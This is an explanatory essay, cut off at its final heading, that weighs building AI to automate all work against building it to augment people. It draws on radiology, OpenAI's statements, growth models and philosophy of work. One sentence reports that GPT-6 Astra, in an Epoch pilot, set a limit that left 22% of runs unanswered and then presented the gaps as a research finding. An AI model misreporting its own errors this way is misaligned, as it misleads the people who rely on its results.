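# Should AI be built to outperform people at all work, or to help people do it?

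## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people normally use their minds for, such as reading, diagnosing, planning and writing computer code. Researchers have long held two ideas of what it is for. Some want machines that can do everything people can do, including their jobs, and eventually do it better. Others want machines that make people more capable, so that a person still does the work and is responsible for the result. Unger and Narayanan (2026), an economist and a computer scientist in the second group, write in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that the prevailing view in Silicon Valley is that the project of AI is "almost entirely" about automating human labour.

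The debate is hard to follow because people use its main terms in different senses, and two people who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

### The terms, applied to a radiologist

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images. Reading one mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is a task, or unit of work, while the radiologist's job is all the tasks that one person does. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) finds 26 other tasks in the job, according to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They include comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. He and two colleagues had earlier examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, so its result may no longer hold, but the distinction between tasks and jobs still does.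 Mollman (2023) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says A.I. tools are ‘very good at doing tasks’* that Altman made the same distinction, saying AI tools were good at tasks but, for the time being, poor at whole jobs.

Automation means a machine takes over a task that a person used to do. A hospital that lets software clear normal mammograms without a doctor looking at them has automated that task. The radiologist still has a job, though perhaps a different one. Augmentation means a machine makes a person better at a task, or able to do a new one, while the person still does it. CT and MRI scanners did this for radiologists by letting them see more. Today's AI can detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and sometimes draft a first interpretation. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, regards this as a different kind of change from the scanners,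 because the software begins to interpret the scans itself.

The line between automating work and augmenting workers is blurry. Software that measures a tumour automates the measuring and, if its measurements are good, augments the radiologist who reads the scan. Two people can therefore describe the same product in opposite ways and both be right, depending on how finely they divide the work. A tool designed to augment people can also fail to do so. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News, for *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to check whether each detection is false. According to the data vendor MedScout, in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), a shortage of radiologists is pushing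 hospitals to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace the people who read scans. MedScout sells into this market, though, and hospitals' motive could change if the shortage ended.

Two more terms, tool AI and AI agent, distinguish systems by who decides what to do next. Tool AI answers, predicts or assists when asked, and leaves the choice of action to a person. For example, it might show a probability of cancer beside a mammogram. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts without a person approving each one. An agent told to handle the morning's mammograms would fetch each patient's earlier scans, write the reports and book the biopsies. Either kind of AI can augment people or replace them. A clinic that has two doctors read every mammogram may decide that one doctor with a good tool is enough, and a radiologist may have an agent collect old scans and be no worse off.

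Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, uses a narrower definition. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he requires only that an AI match most experts at most of the brainwork people do on a computer. He points out that this leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs. By that definition, he judged Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, to be "almost" AGI. An AI could pass his test on all of the radiologist's screen work without being able to sit with a frightened patient.

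Two further terms go beyond AGI. Full automation means that machines can do every paid task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Both terms describe what machines can do, and people might still do some of the work.

As of late 2026, AI can do much professional work passably, but little of it to a professional's standard without help. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has tested this on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design, and marked the results as it would an employee's. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, and the best two met 65% of the items on the marking scheme (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because a person who handed in any of those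 pieces would have had to redo it. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. In November Epoch reported on six models, some of them newer, and again none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch has not handed anyone's whole job over to AI, only part of one task, making basic charts. AI scores lower on freelance work, but its scores are rising fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from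 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), and stronger models have come out since.

### Four questions that people run together

"Should AI replace people or help them?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four:

1. Should anyone build AI that outperforms people at most work? In radiology, this asks whether it would be good for a machine to exist that reads scans better than any doctor.
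2. Should employers use such AI in place of people? Given that machine, should a hospital still employ radiologists?
3. How should companies design the AI tools that people use every day? A scan reader could give a bare verdict, or it could show its reasoning and leave the verdict to the doctor.
4. How fast should all this go?

Different people have the power to decide each one. AI companies and governments decide the first, hospitals and their regulators decide the second, and product teams decide the third. The fourth depends on all of these groups and on their competitors.

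A person's answer to one of these questions also doesn't determine their answers to the others. Someone can want the superhuman scan reader built, because many places have no radiologist, and still want every hospital with radiologists to leave the diagnosis to them. Someone else can favour building AGI but want it twenty years later than the industry does, so that schools, courts and tax systems have time to adjust.

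Unger and Narayanan, for example, are on the augmentation side but give a mixed answer. They call the attempt to automate all human labour unpromising on technical and economic grounds, which is close to a no on the first question. On the second, they write that automation is sometimes good and that some people who resist it do so out of narrow self-interest. Most of their proposals concern the third. They want "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person can step in partway through instead of only accepting or rejecting a finished product.

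Brynjolfsson, who wrote one of the best-known essays in favor of augmentation, does not want to stop work on human-like AI either. He expects large benefits from it, including soaring productivity and more leisure. But he argues that technologists, managers and lawmakers all have more reason to automate than to augment, so society gets more automation than is good for it.

People also confuse what someone expects with what that person wants. In May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Vatican conference that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale, while Altman said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Both men were making forecasts. In Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, the economics writer Noah Smith suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe they are raising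 an alarm, because they think AI progress is inevitable. Most people, he suggests, think society chooses its technology, so when the company building AI warns about it, they hear a threat instead of a forecast.

### Two old ambitions

Both aims are much older than today's AI industry. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his imitation game, which a machine wins if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson argues that thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have pursued the goal of matching human intelligence ever since, whether or not they said so.

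Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, tied that goal to paid work. In a 2005 article he suggested replacing Turing's test with an "employment test", under which AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily perform. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he proposed tracking progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, lists four tests roughly from easiest to hardest. It puts the employment test last, after fooling judges in conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree. OpenAI's definition of AGI also uses paid work as the measure.

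Nilsson's test was whether employers could hand jobs to machines, regardless of whether they actually did. Later users of his idea tend to drop this proviso. He had noticed that the first two questions are separate, and he was asking only the first. But he also called for a focused effort on "strong AI", which aims at human-level ability, rather than "weak AI", which helps people. Brynjolfsson remarks drily that, given those names, it is no surprise that many of the best minds chose strong AI.

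One founding text of the other ambition is "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), by J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who went on to fund much early computing research from inside the US Defense Department. Licklider had logged his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He wanted the computer to take over these tasks while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results. Yet he also thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the brain at most of what it does. The partnership was for the years before that, which he put at 15, though he said it could be 10 or 500. The paper therefore treats augmentation as a long and valuable but temporary stage,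 which makes it awkward to cite in support of making augmentation permanent.

Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who later invented the computer mouse, set no such limit. In "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), he treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system, and proposed to make that system better at dealing with complex problems. One of his examples was an architect altering a building's design on a screen while the computer worked out the consequences of each change. Unger and Narayanan want computer science to return to this tradition, which grew into the study of human-computer interaction.

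### Who stands where now

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up, wants to automate all work and builds training material for AI models to that end. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for what they call pro-worker AI, which makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration want people to stay in charge of AI. Pope Leo XIV sees AI as a new challenge to human dignity and labour. He gave that as a reason for taking the name of Leo XIII, who wrote the Church's major letter on industrial workers.

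Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft took a position between the two sides in November 2025, when he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable systems that always serve people. These systems would mostly address particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and would work within set limits, without the open-ended autonomy that others associate with superintelligence. On the first question, he in effect supports superintelligence in chosen fields but opposes an unbounded general agent. The implications for the second question are much less clear, because a hospital with a system that diagnoses better than all its doctors has a reason to employ fewer of them, even if the company that built the system meant it to serve people.

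### OpenAI's mixed position

OpenAI's leaders have given some answer to all four questions, but their answers don't all favor the same side. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most valuable work, and commits the company to try to build such systems directly, for the benefit of all humanity. In October 2025 the company set target dates for part of this. It planned to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Altman's words quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the second system as fully autonomous and capable of running research projects.

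Altman's public statements shifted during the spring of 2026. In March, according to Fortune (2026), he predicted that chief executives, presidents and leading scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. In April he stressed empowerment in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) and set the goal of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. On 1 May he posted on X that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not "entities to replace them". In the same post, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he called "jobs doomerism" probably wrong in the long run and added that people who did not want to work hard would not have to. Later that month he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong".

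The fullest statement came on 8 June, when Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. They said such a future would be unfulfilling and dangerous. Under their plan, people would still set direction, make trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. But the plan's three goals are an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for every person in the world. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems working "in tandem" with OpenAI's staff might produce a "significant fraction" of its research. They also proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, slow development when necessary.

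Some readers saw this as a retreat. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the "tandem" wording as a step back from the October target, and the call for a possible slowdown as hard to reconcile with the three goals. Noahpinion describes the cynical explanation that the industry had been telling voters its product would put them on welfare permanently, and needed a better pitch before politicians acted. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since Anthropic had been gaining on it and was the company most closely associated with predictions of mass job loss.

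The same essay contains the better defence. Smith calls the shift more evolution than revolution. Altman warned of "a new idle class" in 2014, and in 2021 he expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero. But by 2024, well before AI became so unpopular, he was writing that he had no fear of people running out of things to do. The word "most" in the charter also always left some work for people. Smith thinks the new message could do good even if the people repeating it don't quite believe it, because researchers who start to think of AI as a tool for people may choose different projects.

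Later events make the climbdown reading harder to defend, at least for research. On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had its research intern on schedule, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. It kept March 2028 as the date for the automated AI researcher. By mid-August, its research division was running 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI added that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems carry on improving AI themselves.

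The project and its date stayed the same over the summer, but the description of how the AI researcher would work changed from "fully autonomous" to "under human supervision". Even that change may be smaller than it looks, because "fully autonomous" is The Decoder's phrase, while Altman's own was "true automated AI researcher". We can't tell from the wording whether the supervision will mean much in 2028.

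The four questions help show how much the May and June statements commit OpenAI to. Its answer to the first is still yes. Its answer to the fourth is roughly to move fast but keep the ability to slow down. The talk of tools that augment and elevate is mainly about the third, the design of products. On the second, Altman and Pachocki have ruled out automating everything, but that still allows automating most things, and the decision is largely up to employers anyway. Neowin cites King, the maker of Candy Crush, which laid off developers after they finished building internal AI tools to produce game levels faster.

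## Why would anyone want AI that outperforms people at everything?

The founders of Mechanize want to automate everything, while OpenAI's leaders now say they don't. In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize's Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the benefits of automating every job will probably far outweigh the downsides, so people should try to make it happen sooner. They expect vast material wealth, cures that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today, and an unprecedented age of invention. Eventually, they think, people might be able to end chronic pain, improve their own minds and choose their moods. They also argue, separately, that full automation will happen whatever anyone wants.

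This part of the essay is very short and contains no figures. Barnett and colleagues don't list the drawbacks either, so nobody can check their comparison. Their business also depends on the automation they recommend, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. But economists and philosophers have worked out parts of the same case much more carefully.

### The benefits

The argument for abundance is that the supply of workers limits production. A company can use its profits to build more machines but not more workers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic theory of what happens once machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines. The machine workforce then grows along with output, so the number of people no longer limits how much can be produced.

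If machines replaced labour, natural resources would still be scarce, but they account for less than 5% of income today. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that investment can't increase. Labour and natural resources now take about two thirds of income, so growth is about 1.5 times the rate of progress. Without labour, that share would fall to the 5% for resources, and growth would be 20 times the rate of progress. Growth would therefore be about thirteen times higher than now, even if technological progress didn't speed up.

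Invention would probably speed up too. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Many people would care most about what these researchers did for medicine. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that someone who doubts that economic growth is worth the social disruption might feel differently about several more decades of healthy life.

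Such AI could also relieve people of work they don't want to do. Much paid work is dull, exhausting or dangerous, and people do it because they need the money. Trammell and Korinek hope that automation could free humanity from "millennia of drudgery". This benefit depends on people having an income without a job and being content without one, and neither is certain.

The argument from fairness starts with the people who use a service rather than those who provide it. A woman having a mammogram wants any cancer found, whether by a doctor or a machine. If software finds more cancers than the best radiologist, a hospital that leaves the decision to the radiologist puts a professional role ahead of her health. The argument is stronger in a poor district with no radiologist, where nobody would read the mammogram without the machine. Training a specialist takes many years, while copying software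 costs very little.

On this view, patients are entitled to the best service available, even if no person provides it. This argument is hard to answer, but it has limits. The best service might turn out to be a doctor and a machine together, and some patients value a human being's attention for its own sake. Providing the best service also doesn't require a machine that outperforms people at everything, since an excellent scan reader would be enough for the woman with the mammogram.

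### What a year of delay costs

Advocates of speed add that more people will die if we wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, compares building it to risky heart surgery. The operation might kill the patient, who would otherwise die of the disease.

About 60 million people died in 2023, around three quarters of them from non-communicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, according to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*. The population and death rate in *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, imply 64 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year.

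The number of deaths a year's delay would cause depends on how much AI could reduce mortality. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. In a population of 8.3 billion, about 6 million people would then die each year instead of 64 million, so each year of delay would cause about 58 million deaths. Under the more modest assumption that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths from non-communicable diseases, each year of delay would cause 4.5 million.

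Bostrom then asks how much risk would be worth taking. He puts the average person's remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, and a constant death rate of 0.07% a year would raise it to about 1,400. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success would raise remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 33%. These are break-even points for average life expectancy, and he does not recommend running a 97% risk.

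In practice, the choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when the technology may be safer. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. The table shows the formula's results if safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year.

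| Risk of extinction if launched today | Best delay if success gives 1,400 years of life | Best delay if success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. At a 20% risk, someone who expects a near-cure for ageing should wait less than a year, while someone who expects good but ordinary medical progress should wait more than a decade.

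The case for such AI also depends on how soon the benefits would come. In the model, death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would quickly save many lives, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence's treatments would face the same delays unless it found a way to shorten them. Some people also die from causes that we already know how to prevent. Our World in Data reports that such causes kill millions of young children each year.

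Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he includes this reluctance in his model, the best delays get somewhat longer. They also vary from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than healthy, well-off people would. This is another form of the fairness argument, since the people who decide may be those who can most easily wait.

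Bostrom's argument depends most on considering only people who are alive now. He leaves future generations for later work. If the harm of extinction includes the loss of all future generations, even a small reduction in risk could justify a very long wait, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He summarizes his practical view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely, often for some months or a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that point, because researchers could test the actual system.

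### Why the last few tasks matter so much

Faster cures are a reason to want better research, but not obviously a reason to automate nursing, plumbing and everything else. Advocates of automating all work have to explain why automating most of it would be much less valuable.

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. Even with a better vacuum cleaner, a person still has to be in each room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Economists call the more general version of this idea the weak-link or O-ring model. Michael Kremer developed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The rest of the shuttle, however good, could not make up for a bad seal.

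A simple version of the model is:

*Y* = (average of *x*ᵢʳ)^(1/*r*), with *r* below zero

*Y* is total output and *x*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that the economy produces. Because *r* is negative, a task that machines do in unlimited quantities adds almost nothing to the average, which therefore depends mostly on the scarce tasks. Suppose 100 tasks are equally important, people produce one unit of each, and *r* is −1. Output is then 1. If machines make 90 of the tasks unlimited, the average falls to 10/100, or 0.1, and output rises to 1/0.1, or 10. If they make 99 unlimited, output rises to 100, so automating the first 90 tasks adds only 9 units of output while automating the next nine adds 90. If they make all 100 unlimited, output has no limit.

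These numbers depend on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. An *r* of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) after reviewing earlier estimates. That makes *r* about −2.3 and the gains much smaller.

| Share of tasks with unlimited machine output | Total output if *r* = −1 | Total output with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity |
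|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Both columns hold human effort on each remaining task fixed. In reality, some of the people whose tasks were automated would move to the remaining tasks. If everyone did, each of the last ten tasks would get ten times as much human effort, and with *r* at −1 output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Trammell and Korinek's version of the model includes this shift. It assumes that people can learn the remaining work, which will be true of some people and some work.

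Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the American economy. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and making it unlimited would raise GDP by 2% at most under either elasticity. They also consider unlimited machine output in all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers are paid for, or a third of GDP. That would raise GDP by about 19%, the figure Conversable Economist reports from Charles Jones's summer 2026 article. The gain is so small because the rest of the economy stays as it was.

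There is some historical evidence for weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that a desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the user 100 million times more productive. American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although they are far more powerful and do far more. The model predicts such a fall when something becomes abundant while the tasks around it don't.

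Advocates of full automation can use the model to explain why they want to automate the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only when the last weak links are automated. If 5% of tasks always needed people, unlimited output in all the others would multiply total output by about 3.6, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth since then would not have happened.

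Supporters of augmentation have to take that last figure seriously, but there are two reasons for caution. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over, a step they themselves call "heroic". And in their framework, a better computer takes over some tasks and leaves the person with others, rather than making the person better at a task, so part of what most people would call augmentation counts as automation. The figure shows that machines had to take over more of the work, but not whether they had to take over whole jobs.

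The same model also gives supporters of augmentation an argument. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks are the scarce ones, and automating the rest makes them more valuable. Trammell and Korinek show that automation works like a technology that makes human labour more productive, until machines can do everything or automation advances so fast that people and machines become interchangeable. In slides for a talk, Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Jones argues that automating three quarters of a job can raise the worker's pay, but automating all of it lowers pay.

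Better tools for the people who do the remaining tasks can raise output as much as further automation. With *r* at −1 and 90 of the 100 tasks automated, doubling what people produce in the other ten raises output from 10 to 20, and so does automating five of them. But nobody knows how to keep doubling human performance, whereas machines have kept improving. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5% a year.

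The model doesn't settle how soon this will happen. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links.

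If the economists are right, most of the material abundance is decades away, and hurrying brings little benefit in the meantime. Jones adds that the dangers may come sooner, because a single failure can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before AI has made everyone rich.

### Could narrower AI deliver most of the benefit?

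The main objection to this case is that people could get most of these benefits without building machines that replace them in general. The best-known example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Working out a single shape by experiment could take months or years. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold gave biologists many more protein shapes to work with by automating one very hard task, and it can't hold a conversation or do anyone's job.

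A world with many such systems might have better drugs, better materials and cleaner energy, while people still did most jobs. This is roughly what Suleyman proposes in his plan for superintelligence in chosen fields.

Advocates of general AI reply that human bottlenecks would limit the gains. To turn knowledge of protein shapes into a medicine, someone still has to decide which protein matters in a disease, design a molecule that acts on it, find out whether the molecule is poisonous and test it on patients. As Jones puts it, computers can do certain calculations very fast, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. In the weak-link model, AlphaFold greatly increased one *x*ᵢ and left the others unchanged.

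A general model could in principle work on all of these steps, without a new system for each. In February, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 445* on general models solving proofs at the frontier of mathematics, and AI has solved much harder problems since. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because checking a proof requires no laboratory or patients. OpenAI's research intern works on messier problems, and it still often needs a person to step in on longer tasks. So there are human bottlenecks even in research done on computers, though they may not be permanent.

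The reply is weaker where something other than human effort limits progress. If doctors need to know whether a drug is safe after five years, the trial takes five years, whether people or AI run it. A very capable AI might pick better drugs, so that fewer trials failed, or predict the results well enough to make some trials unnecessary. Automating the jobs of the nurses and administrators who run the trial would make it cheaper but not shorter.

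The objection that narrow AI would be enough therefore holds for some of these benefits but not others. A system that reads medical scans better than any doctor would give patients much of what they are owed in fairness. A set of specialised systems might also contribute a lot to finding cures, though nobody yet knows how much. But material abundance on the scale that Barnett and colleagues describe requires machines to take over nearly all production, including physical work. Even automating all research might not be enough. Trammell and Korinek find that this has uncertain effects on growth by itself, because new ideas may get harder to find and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Automating production, however, raises growth sharply in almost all of their models.

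It may also be hard to automate research and then stop. Trammell and Korinek note that automated researchers would speed up the invention of machines that can do everything else. They think permanently steering technology towards raising the value of human labour would probably be "very inefficient", so a society that did this would give up a growing amount of wealth.

Success with narrow AI would also affect how long it makes sense to delay AGI. Bostrom considers a case in which everyone can see that a medical breakthrough, perhaps from specialised AI, will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. He suggests that it might then make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to see it. The extra risk of dying during those 50 years would be lower than the risk from a ten-year delay at current death rates, and safety researchers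 would have half a century to work.

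## Do people need to be needed at work?

Even if machines brought the abundance that Barnett and colleagues expect, and everyone got a fair share of it, some people would still count the end of work as a loss. They think work gives people things that money can't replace.

The argument often treats being outperformed by a machine and being displaced by one as the same misfortune. A machine outperforms people when it does their work better, and displaces them when nobody will pay for their work or rely on it any more. Chess players have been outperformed but not displaced. An IBM computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat anyone. People still play, and the best players still earn a living because the public wants to watch people play.

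People can also lose their jobs to machines that do the work less well. A hospital might replace a radiologist with software that reads scans slightly worse than she does but costs a hundredth as much.

### The Pope's argument

Pope Leo XIV (2026) gives the religious version of the argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching) about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Leo holds that work is more than a means to an income, so income support can't be a full answer to unemployment. He welcomes machines that spare people drudgery but makes the protection of employment "the general rule".

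The first of these ideas has a long history in the Catholic Church. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II argued that what working does for the worker matters more than what the work produces. On that view, a generous allowance replaces an unemployed man's wage but not the activity through which he developed his abilities and took part in society.

Leo objects to displacing workers, but his position allows a good deal of automation. His rule is a general one, so it has exceptions, and automating a task needn't end a job. His argument also doesn't require people to be better than machines. A hospital could use a scan reader that outperforms all its doctors and still follow the rule, if it kept the doctors in work that patients relied on.

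But protecting a job doesn't always protect the need for it. Suppose a law required the hospital to employ a radiologist whose readings never changed a diagnosis. She would have a salary, colleagues and a title, but nobody would rely on her work, and she would probably know it. In a related criticism from inside the Church, Catholic Stand's essay *Magnifica Humanitas* faults Leo's letter for defending jobs that the technology may be making obsolete instead of describing forms of work that would outlast paid labour, such as care, stewardship and worship.

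Leo's best reply is that most people today have no such alternative. They need a wage, and their jobs take up most of their waking week. A rule that suits them doesn't have to suit a world of full automation.

### What a job provides besides money

The philosophers Gheaus and Herzog (2016), in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, make a secular case that rests on much the same point about time. They identify four benefits that people seek from work in addition to pay:

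- **Excellence** is getting good at something difficult, and producing things that show it.
- **Social contribution** is doing something that other people benefit from.
- **Community** is working with others, on fairly equal terms, towards a shared result.
- **Social recognition** is the respect that people get for what they do.

A job can provide some of the goods of work without the others. Gheaus and Herzog describe a lonely gravedigger who makes an important contribution but has no colleagues, little recognition and no sense of mastery. Some people who worked in finance before the 2008 crash had all three but contributed little or did harm.

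Gheaus and Herzog argue that money can't buy these goods, that very many people want them, and that those who must work long hours have few chances to get them outside their jobs. They conclude that an economy is unjust if it prevents people from getting them, in their jobs or elsewhere. They don't claim that only jobs can provide these goods, and they say a universal basic income would "significantly weaken" the case for providing them through employment, as would much shorter working hours.

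AI puts some of the four goods at more risk than others. Excellence concerns a person's relation to her own work, so people can still achieve it when a machine does the work better, as they do in chess. With enough time and good teachers, they can also achieve it after losing a job. People can find community outside work, in choirs, sports clubs and political campaigns, though Gheaus and Herzog think working together is a distinctive experience. Recognition depends on what people in a society choose to admire.

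Social contribution is the benefit of work that AI threatens most, because people can't contribute by doing what no one needs. Even a machine that only outperforms people threatens this benefit. A radiologist, for example, does not help her patients by insisting on reading scans that software reads better.

This matters more if contribution is what makes the other goods worth having at work. *Good Work*, a philosophical paper that criticises Gheaus and Herzog on this point, argues that most people will want work, and self-realisation through work, only if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. If so, a hobby is a poor replacement for a job, since it mainly benefits the person who has it. In an interview quoted in Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel attributes much of today's populist anger to working people's sense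 that society rewards and honours those who manage money more than those who produce valuable goods. These people have jobs but feel that others don't value what they contribute.

Keeping a job may not protect excellence either. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that achievement is a key part of meaningful work, and that automation opens "achievement gaps", in which the work succeeds but no person can take much credit for it. A radiologist who approves a machine's correct diagnosis still has a job, and her patient is well served, but the diagnosis is hardly her achievement. Danaher and Nyholm treat this as the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. Achievement gaps are awkward for supporters of augmentation, because a tool can take away the part of a job that someone was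 proud of even if she keeps the job.

How worrying this is depends on how strong the claim is. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) distinguishes a weak version, that automation may close off some achievements, from a strong version, that people end up with fewer chances to achieve things overall. The weak version is easy to accept. Judging the strong version requires weighing the losses against everything AI newly makes possible, such as a composer without an orchestra hearing her symphony, and nobody has worked out that balance.

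### The case for a life without jobs

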